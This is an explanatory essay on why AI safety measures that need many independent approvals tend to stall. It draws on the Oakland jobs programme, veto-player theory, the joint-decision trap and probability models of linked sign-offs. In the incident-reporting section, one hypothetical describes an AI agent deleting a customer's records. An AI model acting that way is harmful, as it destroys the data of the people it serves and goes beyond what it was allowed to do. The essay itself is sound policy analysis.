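# Why AI safety measures that need many independent sign-offs tend to stall

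## The Oakland project and what counts as a sign-off

Most public measures need the agreement of more than one body. A legislature passes a law, a finance ministry releases the money, a regulator writes the detailed rules, and often a local authority or a private company has to cooperate. Each of these agreements is a sign-off, meaning one that a particular actor must give before the measure can go ahead. Political scientists have long studied what happens to measures that need many sign-offs. Their question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because many proposals to make AI safer depend on agreement among several governments, agencies and companies.

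Much of the research goes back to *Implementation* (third edition 1984), in which Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky asked why a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, had produced so little. The first edition came out in 1973 as part of the Oakland Project, a set of studies of the city by Berkeley scholars. NASA, the Urban Institute and the federal housing department paid for the project, according to the essay *The Oakland Project and Its Legacy*. Wicker (1973) reported in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* that the research took four years and hundreds of interviews.

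### What happened in Oakland

Congress created the Economic Development Administration (EDA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, in August 1965. Its main job was to pay for public works in areas of high unemployment. In 1966 it chose Oakland for a package of about $23 million, which it expected to produce 3,000 jobs for the city's minority residents within a few years.

Under the plan for an aircraft hangar, for example, the EDA would give money to the Port of Oakland, a local public body, which would build the hangar and lease it to World Airways, a private airline. In return, World Airways would hire people who had been out of work for a long time. Many of them lacked the skills for the jobs, so the plan also included a training course. O'Toole (2011) writes in *The EDA in Oakland* that, at the start, Congress had appropriated the money, local actors seemed well disposed and there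 was little visible conflict. Several years later, almost nothing had happened on the ground.

Most of the problems were small. World Airways refused any contract term that would let the EDA take money back if hiring fell short, and agreed only to supply a hiring plan. In 1968 the Port found that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than expected and asked the EDA to cover the difference. The EDA used the request to press World Airways on hiring, then turned the Port down early in 1969. Around the same time, World Airways replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer minority jobs. The training course went through nearly two years of review before the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare rejected it in 1968. Contracts for the architects' plans came only in mid-1971, almost six years after Congress acted.

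By 1969 the EDA had spent just $3 million in Oakland, according to *Boekbespreking van: Implementation* (Maarse, 1976), a Dutch review of the book *Implementation*. Estimates based on the book put new jobs at about 100 at most, and few went to the long-term unemployed.

The city's mayor, John Reading, disputed this in a letter of December 1973, quoted in Miernyk's *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* (1977). He cited a report from the Port that a new marine terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 percent of them for minority workers. Miernyk tried to check this but could not, because the regular employment statistics covered five counties at once. The Port's total may also not measure the same thing as the figure Reading disputed, since it could include any job on those sites. The amount spent is uncertain too. Miernyk gives more than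 $26 million on fifty-three projects by the end of 1972, but that number comes from a directory of approved projects, so it probably includes money that the EDA had promised and not yet paid. The years of delay to the hangar are better established than any of the job totals.

Pressman and Wildavsky then counted 30 decision points, meaning moments when somebody had to decide before work could continue. These required 70 sign-offs, which the book calls "clearances". This count made the book famous. Maarse reports that planners had foreseen some of the decision points but that most came as a surprise. The book describes the causes of the failure as "of a prosaic and everyday character". People had to keep to agreements after making them, and many participants had to give many approvals.

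This is only one case, so it is limited evidence. Maarse thought the book generalised from it too readily, and O'Toole describes the book's theory as fitted to a gripping story afterwards. There are also other explanations for the result. Miernyk considers Oakland a very difficult target from the start, because so many of its unemployed young people had dropped out of school without basic skills. The book also blames the design of the subsidy, which paid for companies' buildings and equipment on the promise that they would hire the right people later. If that criticism is correct, quicker sign-offs would have produced a hangar sooner but perhaps not many more jobs.

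### The basic terms

Writers on this subject use several words that sound alike. The table fixes their meaning.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | An agreement that one particular actor must give before a measure can go ahead | The Oakland training course needed the approval of the federal health and welfare department. |
| Decision point | A moment at which work cannot continue without one or more sign-offs | Before training could start in Oakland, at least five organisations had to approve the course. |
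| Veto point | A place in a procedure where a refusal, or mere inaction, stops the measure | A bill dies because a committee chair never puts it on the agenda. |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides | Where no law requires a permit, a company can release a new AI model without waiting for anyone. |
| Capacity | The staff, skill, money and leadership attention an agency has for its task | A testing office with wide legal powers and no engineers has very little capacity. |
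| Accountability | A known decision-maker must give reasons, and somebody else can review the decision and correct or overrule it | An official blocks a shipment of chips and publishes the reasons, and a court can reverse the decision. |

The term "veto player" comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, who defined it in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. A veto point is the place where a veto player can withhold that agreement. Some authors use "veto point" more loosely, for any place where somebody could have stepped in. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on the military use of AI research, lists paper publication, system licensing, university partnerships and government funding as veto points. None of the four had a working review, so in practice none required a sign-off.

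Sign-offs are independent when one actor's answer does not change the probability of another's. The sign-offs of two regulators are nearly independent if the regulators never talk to each other and apply different tests, but far from independent if both wait to see what the finance ministry does.

The Oakland hangar stayed unbuilt when the parties failed to agree. If the parties to an AI safety measure fail to agree, the measure is not adopted either, but the AI development it was supposed to control continues. Delay therefore favors the people who would have to obey the rule over the people who want it.

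### Different stages, and different kinds of veto

It matters when a sign-off falls due. Some sign-offs are needed to adopt a rule, such as a vote in parliament. Others come afterwards, when an agency has to find a budget, hire staff and write guidance to put the rule into effect. Others arise each time somebody applies the rule to a single case, such as one company's request to export one batch of chips. Van Meter and Van Horn's *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) defines implementation as starting only once a law has passed and the funds are committed, or a court has ruled. On that definition Oakland was purely a problem of implementation, because all 70 sign-offs in the count were part of carrying out a programme that Congress had already approved.

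The stages also contribute very different numbers of sign-offs. Suppose a rule needs four sign-offs to adopt, three to put into effect and two for each case. Over a hundred cases it needs 207 sign-offs, and 200 of them come from the stage that seemed to need the fewest. Removing one of the four adoption sign-offs would change little about how the rule runs day to day, although that one may have been the hardest to get.

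A veto can be formal, based on a constitution, statute or contract, or informal, when a measure will not work without somebody's cooperation. The book chapter *Veto Players* makes a similar distinction between actors who get their power from a constitution and actors who acquire it through politics, such as a party that joins a governing coalition. In Oakland, the health and welfare department had to approve the training course, so its refusal was a formal veto. World Airways had no legal power over federal spending, but its reported threat to walk away mattered because it was the tenant, and there was no point in building a hangar without one.

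An informal veto can also be a delay, with nobody refusing anything. The EDA set up a special task force of mostly young staff to speed up the Oakland work, but its own Washington office apparently did not share the task force's urgency, and Miernyk sees no evidence that the task force sped anything up. Such delays make sign-offs hard to count. The statute lists too few of them, but there is no obvious upper limit if everyone able to slow things down is included.

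### Three kinds of AI safety measure

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips are an attractive place to intervene because they are highly specialised, come from a concentrated supply chain and can be withheld from a buyer. The amount of computation can also trigger other rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and suggests that governments let companies buy the newest chips in bulk only if they accept regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges controls built into the hardware to be feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice", so some of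 them are delayed by unfinished engineering as well as by politics.

Model evaluation is structured testing of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it follows instructions it should refuse. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The developer, a government agency or an outside group can run the tests, and this choice largely determines how many parties have to agree before testing can begin. In a lighter version, the developer does the testing and only has to share the results with the government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes this among the duties it sets out, along with notifying the government before a frontier training run.

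Under incident reporting, people are required or invited to tell an authority about harm, or near-harm, involving an AI system. A hospital might report that a diagnostic tool missed several cancers, or a software company might report that an AI agent deleted a customer's records. Unlike evaluation, which is done to find problems in advance, reporting happens after an incident, and only if someone at the scene decides it is worth reporting.

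### Four ways to stall

"Stall" can mean that a government never adopts a measure, adopts it late, adopts it in a weakened form, or adopts it in full but does not carry it out. The Oakland programme as a whole stalled in the last sense, since it had a law and a budget but achieved very little. But its parts stalled in the other senses. The training course never won approval, the hangar ran years late, and the airline's second hiring plan was weaker than its first.

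Treating these outcomes as the same leads to bad inferences. A bill that fails in parliament is evidence about the sign-offs needed for adoption, but not about whether an agency could have enforced the law. An unenforced rule may reflect a lack of capacity, even if it needed few sign-offs. A weakened rule is harder to interpret, because its supporters may have had to weaken it to get it passed. And some measures fail through no fault in the process, because the people who had to agree examined them properly and found them bad.

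Lateness can only be judged against some standard. Maarse points out that even the line between delay and failure depends on one's perspective, and quotes the book's acknowledgment of this: "When perspectives differ, so also do measures of success." An airline that eventually gets its hangar may be content with a schedule that is useless to somebody who needed a job in 1966. For AI, a sensible standard is whether the rule arrives before the models it was written for are out of date.

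There are four main views on why AI safety measures that need many sign-offs so often stall, and how far the number of sign-offs is to blame. Pressman and Wildavsky hold that every added sign-off lowers the chance of success, because the probabilities of agreement multiply. Critics of that calculation reply that one agreement makes the next more likely, and that a patient sponsor can ask again after a refusal. Others think the number of sign-offs matters little, and that measures stall because of determined opposition or because an agency is too weak to do the work. Defenders of sign-offs argue that when many people can stop a measure, many people have also checked it, which prevents errors and abuses of power.

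## The view that every added sign-off lowers the chance of success

Pressman and Wildavsky saw Oakland as an example of what normally happens, rather than as bad luck. *Can Implementation Work?*, an online text on carrying out policy, quotes their conclusion that the "normal expectation" should be for new programmes to "fail to get off the ground", and that at best they take considerable time to start. This applies even to programmes that nobody opposes. Every office may support a plan, but one has a lawyer with doubts, another has already spent the year's budget, and a third has more urgent work. If enough offices are in that position, at least one will probably fail to deliver an agreement the plan needs.

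### Multiplying the probabilities

Take a measure that needs the agreement of two agencies, each of which agrees nine times out of ten. Out of 100 such measures, 90 get past the first agency, and 90 percent of those, or 81, get past the second as well. A third agency with the same record leaves about 73. If n actors must all agree, each agrees with probability p, and the sign-offs are independent, then the chance P of getting every one of them is

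P = p × p × … × p = p^n

Unless p is 1, each added sign-off lowers P. The table applies the formula to the 70 sign-offs in Oakland and gives the number of sign-offs at which failure becomes more likely than success.

| Chance that each actor agrees | Chance of getting all 70 sign-offs | Number of sign-offs that brings the odds below one half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.00000016 (about 1 in 6 million) | 4 |
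| 90% | 0.0006 (about 1 in 1,600) | 7 |
| 95% | 0.028 (about 1 in 36) | 14 |
| 99% | 0.49 (just under 1 in 2) | 69 |

A 90 percent chance of getting all 70 sign-offs requires each actor to approve about 99.85 percent of requests, refusing only about one in 665.

This is easy to miss when judging one agreement at a time, because an official who says yes 95 percent of the time seems unlikely to block anything. Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) calls the result a paradox, since on these figures it is hard to see how any federal programme succeeds, and examines where the probabilities come from. They are assumptions, not measurements from Oakland, and raising p from 95 to 99 percent raises the chance of success from 1 in 36 to almost 1 in 2. The formula therefore shows that, if its assumptions hold, each extra sign-off makes failure more likely and the effect builds up faster than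 most people would guess, but it cannot establish how likely the Oakland programme was to fail.

The calculation also shows roughly how much a reformer gains by simplifying. If each actor has a 95 percent chance of approving, cutting the 70 sign-offs to 35 raises the chance of success from about 3 percent to 17 percent. Keeping all 70 but halving each actor's refusal rate, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, has almost the same effect. Merging a few dozen approvals may well be easier than halving the refusal rate at 70 offices.

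Real actors differ in how likely they are to agree, so the chance of success is the product of their individual probabilities. It can never be higher than the smallest of them. If 69 actors each agree with probability 99.9 percent and one agrees with probability 30 percent, the chance of success is 28 percent, mostly because of that one actor. Critics of the formula object that it assumes actors decide independently and gives each only one chance to answer.

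### The cost of waiting

Suppose instead that every actor is certain to agree. The formula then gives a probability of success of 1, but each sign-off still takes time, because somebody has to read the file, call the meeting and sign the letter. If each of 70 sign-offs takes three weeks and each actor waits for the one before, the series takes 210 weeks, or about four years.

Asking all the actors at a decision point at once shortens the delay. The 70 sign-offs in Oakland fell at 30 decision points, so they would take 90 weeks this way if every actor took exactly three weeks. When times vary, the total is longer on average, because each decision point takes as long as its slowest actor. If two actors each take either one week or five, with equal chances, each takes three weeks on average but the pair takes four.

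The Oakland case fits this argument at least as well as the multiplication of probabilities. A flat refusal ended the training course, but the hangar's problems were mostly delays and renegotiation.

Waiting also changes what people are willing to agree to. Officials leave, and their successors may want to review the plan, so a delay can add sign-offs. Money and interest run out too. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, describes how this happened to a West German plan for schools. A constitutional reform of 1969 allowed the federal government and the states to plan education together, and the plan needed the agreement of nine of the eleven state premiers. The first drafts were too progressive for the conservative states, so negotiators produced weaker and weaker versions while the existing policies stayed in place. Public enthusiasm for reform faded, an economic crisis after 1974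 took away much of the money, and the governments gave up in 1982.

Unlike the participants in Oakland, these governments disagreed about the substance from the start, so delay alone did not cause the plan to fail. But delay made the damage worse. Progressives and conservatives had shared some goals for expanding education, and according to Scharpf, the long dispute eventually frustrated those as well.

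### Veto players

Tsebelis reaches a related conclusion without using probabilities. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, he defines the "winset" as the set of changes that all the veto players would prefer to the status quo. He proves that adding a player can shrink the winset or leave it the same, but never enlarge it, because any change that satisfies four players must also satisfy any three of them.

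In a simple example, a country has no rule on testing AI models before release, and ministers are discussing how many days of testing to require. A safety agency would like 90 days, a science ministry 60 and a trade ministry 30. Each prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal. The safety agency would therefore accept anything up to 180 days in place of the present zero, since 180 is as far from 90 as zero is. If the trade ministry must also agree, the limit falls to 60 days, because beyond that it would rather have no rule. Giving the science ministry a veto too would leave the limit at 60, because that ministry would accept anything up to 120 days.

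Tsebelis explains in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) that the two outer players have "absorbed" the one in the middle. Any proposal that both outer players prefer to the status quo is one the middle player prefers too. Everyone on the proposal's side of the point halfway between the status quo and the proposal prefers the proposal, and if both outer players are on that side, anyone between them must be there too. The same reasoning works when policies differ in several respects, with a dividing plane in place of the halfway point.

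A newcomer whose preference falls outside the existing range can make approval harder. An industry ministry that wanted only five days of testing would lower the limit from 60 days to 10, and one that wanted no testing would block every rule.

The effect of an added sign-off also depends on what the law already requires. If the law already required 45 days, the trade ministry would accept only a shorter period and the safety agency only a longer one, so no change could satisfy both, whether or not the science ministry had a say.

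Who makes the proposal can matter as much as the number of players. With the limit at 60 days, a safety agency that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would ask for just under 60. The trade ministry in the same position would ask for 30. *Veto Players* points out that this advantage shrinks as the set of acceptable changes shrinks, and disappears when no change is possible.

French politics offers a real case of absorption. Some government ordinances needed the president's signature, which made little difference when the president belonged to the same majority as the government. When François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority under the same formal requirement, he refused to sign, and the majority had to pass the measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

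Tsebelis also warns that a constitution may not list every obstacle a bill faces. The United States has three veto players on paper: the House, the Senate and the president. But he noted that ending debate on a bill took three-fifths of the Senate, so an important bill usually needed some minority-party votes even when one party controlled all three.

Tsebelis's result is weaker than the claim that every added sign-off lowers the chance of success. If the probabilities of agreement are multiplied, an extra actor lowers that chance unless its agreement is certain, but in Tsebelis's theory an extra actor does no harm if its views lie between those of the others. However, the theory covers only what actors want, not how long they take to answer. In the testing example, adding the science ministry would not change which rules were possible, but the others might still wait three weeks for its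 letter.

### Evidence from European legislation

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested the theory on labour law. He looked at significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991, and compared them with the number of parties in each government and the ideological distance between those parties. Governments whose parties were further apart ideologically produced fewer significant laws. Governments that lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors produced more.

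Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) report in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* that the sample contained only 75 laws and that, when Tsebelis separated the governments by type, the effect of distance stayed statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets. These are coalitions that need every member party for their majority.

Angelova and her colleagues then ran a much larger test, using about 5,600 important reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in thirteen West European countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. They collected the reforms from more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. They found no support for the theory across all governments taken together, but in minimal winning cabinets, a greater distance between the most extreme parties did reduce the number of reforms.

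The exception makes sense because distance mattered only in governments where each party could block a law and no outside party had to agree. In an oversized coalition, the other parties can outvote at least one member and keep their majority. A minority government needs opposition votes, which a count of governing parties leaves out. The same pattern had appeared in Tsebelis's smaller sample, so it is probably not an accident. But Tsebelis had argued that all governing parties are veto players, whatever the type of government, and that broader version of his theory did badly.

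Other results are mixed. Angelova and colleagues review an analysis by Boockmann that found no support for the theory. It is closer to the problem of AI treaties, because it covers the ratification of 52 international labour conventions in 17 democracies. Angelova and colleagues also found in their own data that governments introduced more reforms when the economy was doing badly. A party's willingness to agree evidently varies, although the multiplication treats it as a fixed p.

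All these studies count decisions to adopt something, so they cannot show whether seventy approvals after adoption do the damage Pressman and Wildavsky believed they did.

### The joint-decision trap

When governments have to keep making decisions together for decades, the first agreement may be the easiest. Scharpf studied this in West German federalism and in the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. He traced the difficulty to the fact that central decisions depended directly on the agreement of the member governments, and that this agreement had to be unanimous or nearly so.

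The first condition tended to bring about the second. In West Germany, ministries often sought near-unanimous agreement even where the law allowed a majority to decide. States that would have gained from siding with the federal government held back until almost all the others agreed.

Such arrangements get stuck because of what happens when governments fail to agree. Each is free to act alone until they adopt a common policy, which then stays in force unless they all agree to change it. A policy that suited everyone at the start can therefore stay in place after it stops being useful, because a single government that still benefits from it can block any change. The members may also have given up the power to deal with the problem themselves.

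In the early 1970s, for example, the West German federal government and the states agreed on economic criteria for choosing which poor regions to aid, most of them rural or near the eastern border. After 1974 unemployment in some old industrial regions rose above the level in many of the subsidised areas, but the governments could not agree to move the money. Instead, the federal government paid for extra programmes on top of the old ones. Scharpf describes the result as contradictory subsidies that revived the competition between regions that the original policy was supposed to end. The governments still spent plenty of money, so counting new programmes would not have revealed the problem.

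An AI treaty could have the same problem. Suppose it applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and changing that threshold required every member's consent. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, a single government could stop the threshold from being lowered.

The procedure itself is also hard to reform. Through the 1970s the German federal government wanted quick action on unemployment and inflation. The states were willing to compromise on the policies, but over time they gained revenue and more control over later decisions, which the federal government kept accepting because its problems were urgent. Scharpf calls the arrangement a "local optimum", meaning that it produces worse policy than a single government could, but no participant with the power to change it expects to gain from a small step away.

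His claim about unanimous decisions excluded one-off deals and groups that members can easily leave. Members can do better if they treat the matter as a common problem and settle separately who pays, though he thought this was hard to sustain once they distrust one another or think the shares are unfair. A crisis can also break the pattern.

In 1987 the Single European Act gave the European Community more scope to decide by qualified majority, which requires more than half the votes but not all of them. A year later, Scharpf expected that this might make little difference in practice, because the governments shared an interest in keeping their vetoes. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that Europe completed its single market within five years. He attributes this to the change from many veto players to one collective player. The outcome counts against Scharpf's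 forecast, but it does not isolate the effect of the voting rule, because in the same act the governments also committed to completing the market by the end of 1992.

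## The view that sign-offs are linked and can be won by persistence

Elinor Bowen answered Pressman and Wildavsky in a 1982 article, which Alexander discusses alongside their formula. She used more of probability theory than they had, allowing sponsors to ask for approval more than once and one actor's answer to affect another's. Her conclusions about programmes like the one in Oakland were far more hopeful.

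Bowen also gave sponsors four pieces of advice: persist, package sign-offs together, start a bandwagon, and reduce the policy. The table gives an example of each for a measure that needs 70 sign-offs, each with a 90 percent chance of approval. The numbers are illustrative and are not Bowen's results or measurements from a real programme.

| Tactic | Assumption | Chance of getting every sign-off |
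|---|---|---|
| None | One request to each actor | 0.0006 |
| Persistence | Up to two independent requests to each actor | 0.49 |
| Persistence | Up to three independent requests to each actor | 0.93 |
| Packaging | Ten packages of seven sign-offs, each package with a 90% chance | 0.35 |
| Bandwagon | Each approval cuts the next actor's chance of refusing by a tenth | 0.36 |
| Reducing the policy | A smaller version that needs only 20 sign-offs | 0.12 |

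### Asking again

A sponsor who can ask twice gets the sign-off if the actor agrees the first time, or refuses and then agrees. The chance of this is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.99. Asking twice therefore cuts the failure rate at each office from one in ten to one in a hundred, and makes getting all 70 sign-offs almost 800 times as likely.

All of this assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. An official who refused because the year's budget had run out may well agree next year, but one who thinks the measure is illegal will probably refuse again. If second requests succeed only half the time, the chance of getting each sign-off is 95 percent, and the chance of getting all 70 is about 3 percent instead of 49 percent. If one refusal in ten is final, repeated requests cannot raise the chance of getting all 70 above 49 percent.

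Asking again also takes time. On average, seven of the 70 actors will refuse the first request. If each repeat takes three weeks, that adds 21 weeks to the 210 the series already takes. If each repeat has to wait a year for the next budget, and the refusals come one after another, that adds seven years, and by then a rule written for today's frontier models would be useless. Some retries are much quicker, as in 2026, when the US government revived a stalled order on testing AI models before release within two weeks.

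### Packages, bandwagons and smaller policies

Packaging means asking for several sign-offs in one decision. The table's 90 percent chance for each package is generous, because seven independent sign-offs at 90 percent each would all come through only 48 percent of the time, and combining them in one request does not by itself change that. A package helps if one senior official has the authority to settle all seven questions, or if an office will accept an item it dislikes to get another it wants. Any chance above 48 percent is an improvement, but each of the ten packages needs about a 93 percent chance to give the whole measure even odds.

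Trades of this sort are common in law-making. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, examined ten pieces of environmental legislation to see how sponsors could spread the gains and losses, for example by coupling a policy with other legislation or phasing it in. In his theory, the chance of adoption depends on who gains, who loses and by how much, so the designer of a policy can partly control it. But a package attracts opponents as well as supporters. People who oppose either AI testing or subsidies for data centres might oppose a bill that joined the two, and one unacceptable item could defeat six others that would have passed alone.

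A bandwagon can form without bargaining if actors are more willing to agree once others have. In the table's example, the first actor refuses 10 percent of the time, but after 19 approvals the twentieth refuses only about 1.4 percent of the time. Most of the risk of refusal therefore comes early, so a sponsor has reason to begin with the friendliest office. Suppose one office refuses 10 percent of requests and another 40 percent, and approval by either halves the other's chance of refusing. Asking the friendlier office first gives a 72 percent chance of getting both approvals, while asking the harder one first gives 57 percent. If the two decisions were independent, the order would not affect the odds, and it would make more sense to start with the harder office to find out early if the measure was going to fail.

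An approval can also make the next one harder to get. The last actor to sign knows that everyone else is waiting and can ask for something in return. The West German states in Scharpf's study each held back until almost all the others had agreed, so momentum from earlier approvals could not help whoever had to move first.

Reducing the policy means dropping the parts that need the most sign-offs or that people object to most. It works well with the other tactics. For example, a measure cut to 35 sign-offs, with two independent requests for each, has a 70 percent chance of passing. It is also the easiest tactic to misuse, because a sponsor can always improve the odds by asking for less.

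Suppose a strict AI testing law would do 100 units of good and has a 5 percent chance of passing. A moderate version would do 40 units and has a 50 percent chance. A token version, which lets companies describe their own testing in whatever terms they like, would do 5 units and has a 95 percent chance. On average, the strict law yields 5 units, the moderate one 20 and the token one just under 5. The moderate law is the best choice, but anyone who measured success by whether a law passed would choose the token one. Weakening a measure also doesn't guarantee agreement. The West German education plan became weaker with each draft and still failed.

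### When one cause lies behind many answers

Sign-offs can also be linked without any actor paying attention to the others. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a government's leadership backs a measure. If it does, each of 70 offices approves with probability 0.999. If it does not, each approves with probability 0.80. The chance of getting every sign-off is then

0.6 × 0.999^70 + 0.4 × 0.80^70 ≈ 0.56

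The offices' average approval rate is about 92 percent. Raising that to the 70th power gives a 0.003 chance that all 70 approve, which is too low by a factor of about 200. The average is correct, but the calculation treats the offices' decisions as independent when they all depend on the same large uncertainty about the leadership.

Engineers know the same effect as a danger. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, maintains a database of "common-cause failures" at commercial nuclear power plants with the Idaho National Laboratory. One criterion for an entry is that two or more components fail, work badly or have a defect that would make them fail when needed. If two backup pumps each fail 10 percent of the time, both fail 1 percent of the time when they are independent, but 10 percent of the time when the same fault always disables both. The shared fault makes the plant less safe because it needs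 only one working pump. A safety measure needs every sign-off, so it is more likely to pass when offices tend to agree. Two offices that each approve 90 percent of requests will both approve 81 percent of the time if they are independent, 90 percent if they always agree, and 80 percent if they are rivals who never refuse the same request.

The range widens with more offices. For 70 sign-offs at 90 percent each, the chance of getting them all can be anywhere from zero to 90 percent, depending on how the offices' decisions are linked. The number of sign-offs and the average approval rate are therefore not enough for a forecast.

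When sign-offs share a cause, a sponsor can gain more by working on that cause than by asking each office again. In the example with the leadership, asking every office twice raises the chance of success only from 56 to about 62 percent, but increasing the chance of the leadership's support from 60 to 80 percent raises the chance of success to 75 percent. These links are probably stronger among agencies that answer to one president than among governments that sign a treaty, since no one has authority over the governments.

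The same link means that one election can turn all seventy offices against a measure, which would not happen if they were unconnected. If the leadership starts out in favour but has a 20 percent chance each year of changing its mind or losing office, and either would end the measure, the chance of success over four years falls from 56 percent to about 23.

### What early approvals reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made a similar objection to multiplying probabilities in a 2016 post on what he called the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25 percent chance, while prediction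 markets put it at 74 percent. Yudkowsky argued that each probability should assume success at all the earlier stages, and that people find it hard to imagine how much a run of successes should change their minds.

In the leadership example, before any office has answered, there is a 60 percent chance that the leadership backs the measure. After ten approvals in a row, that chance rises to about 93 percent, because ten approvals would be unlikely without the leadership's support. The chance that all 60 remaining sign-offs come through is then 88 percent. Multiplying the average approval rate across those 60 would still give less than 1 percent.

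Yudkowsky also warns that people tend to assign middling probabilities, so anyone can make an outcome look hopeless by dividing it into enough stages. This applies to Oakland's 70 sign-offs, some of which may have been formalities with a 99.9 percent chance of approval. He adds that a list of stages can leave out other routes to the same result.

Yudkowsky's post drew some fair objections. It accused Jeff Kaufman of these mistakes in estimating the chance that cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was much more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. He is right that multiplying the probabilities is fine if each one takes the earlier answers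 into account. Silver's forecast is also only one case, and Yudkowsky concedes that a low starting estimate might not have been crazy.

Optimists can make the opposite mistake. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that adding up many routes to success, each slightly overestimated, can make almost anything look likely. If a measure has five mutually exclusive routes to adoption, each with a 10 percent chance, its total chance is 50 percent, but someone who guessed 15 percent for each would get 75 percent. Bowen's tactics make this error easy, because a sponsor can nearly always think of one more person to ask or one more way to word the request.

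### Alexander's objections

Alexander concluded that Pressman and Wildavsky's supposed proof depends on its assumptions and computations, that its probability estimates have no empirical basis, and that its model fits only one special case of implementation.

The first two criticisms apply almost as strongly to Bowen's optimism as to the original pessimism, because her forecasts need the same guessed probabilities, plus a guess at how often a second request succeeds. Her argument is best read as showing only that the low forecast does not follow from the number of sign-offs, not that programmes usually succeed.

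A stronger criticism is that the formula does not fit every programme. It applies only when the required agreements are fixed in advance and all of them are essential. In Oakland, most of the decision points came as a surprise. Elsewhere, a sponsor may replace an unwilling partner or drop a component, so that a refusal changes the programme without ending it.

Alexander also suggests that success may require organisations to depend on one another. If he is right, removing sign-offs can also remove something the programme needs. In Oakland, a plan without World Airways would have had one fewer party to satisfy, but it would also have lacked an employer to hire people. An AI testing agency might likewise find it easier to work without the developers' agreement, but then be unable to run its tests without their engineers.

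### How to tell whether sign-offs are linked

Records of actual requests could settle much of this. If 100 measures each need ten sign-offs, each sign-off is granted 90 percent of the time, and the sign-offs are independent, about 35 measures will get all ten, 39 will be refused once, 19 twice and 7 three or more times. If a single cause decides all ten sign-offs on a measure, 90 measures will get all ten and the other 10 will get none. Real results would presumably fall between the two, and the more the refusals cluster in a few measures, the stronger the link.

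This comparison requires answers from every office, including those that would have answered after the first refusal. If sponsors give up at the first refusal, no measure will have more than one refusal on record, whether or not the sign-offs are linked. The number of measures that get through is still useful evidence, because many more than 35 in 100 would be hard to explain if the sign-offs were independent.

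Clustering does not show why the answers go together. Researchers who study welfare face the same problem, because people who receive benefits in one period are more likely to receive them in the next. Chay, Hoynes and Hyslop distinguish "true" state dependence, in which being on welfare itself changes a person's preferences or opportunities, from a "spurious" kind, in which some people were always more likely to be on welfare. A bandwagon, in which one approval brings about the next, resembles the true kind, while approvals that all come from the leadership's support resemble the spurious kind.

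Counting sign-offs cannot separate the two explanations. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* reports that early researchers on accident proneness tried and failed to separate them using the number of accidents each person had, and that Bates and Neyman showed in 1951 that doing so requires each person's history over time. For sign-offs, that means recording who received each request, when they answered and what they already knew about the other answers.

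Accidents of timing would be especially useful for telling whether one sign-off encourages others or all of them have a shared cause. If one committee meets only in January, some measures will get its approval early and others late for reasons unrelated to their merits. If other offices then approve the early group more often, that suggests the committee's approval influenced them. If approvals rise at many offices just after a new minister takes over, before any office has seen another sign, a shared cause is the better explanation.

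Comparing how often first and second requests succeed would test the case for persistence. If the rates are similar, most refusals were probably due to temporary problems with budget or timing. A much lower rate for second requests would suggest that the objections were firm. Even a high rate could overstate the value of persistence, because sponsors tend to ask again where they expect a different answer.

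A sponsor who mistakes one kind of link for the other can waste a concession. Weakening a rule to win an early signature may help if other offices follow the first one, but if they are all waiting to hear from the minister, the signature will not persuade them.

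## The view that opposition and weak agencies matter more than the count

Opposition to a safety measure may explain both why it needs many sign-offs and why it fails, since an industry that dislikes a rule can press for extra reviews. An agency with too few people takes months over each approval, so even a short list of sign-offs causes long delays. Shortening the list would leave the main obstacle, whether opposition or understaffing, in place.

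Suppose contested measures need ten sign-offs and fail 80 percent of the time, while uncontested measures need three and fail 20 percent of the time. Measures that need more sign-offs would then fail four times as often, even if opposition caused all the extra failures.

### Six conditions for carrying out a law

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian tried to work out what a law needs if officials are to carry it out successfully. Sabatier (1986), in *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation Research*, lists six conditions:

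1. The law has clear and consistent objectives.
2. It rests on a sound theory of what will produce the result, and officials control the means.
3. It organises the work so that officials and the people it regulates are likely to comply.
4. The officials in charge are committed and skilful.
5. Interest groups, legislators and executive leaders continue to support it.
6. Social and economic conditions do not change so much that they undermine the support or the theory.

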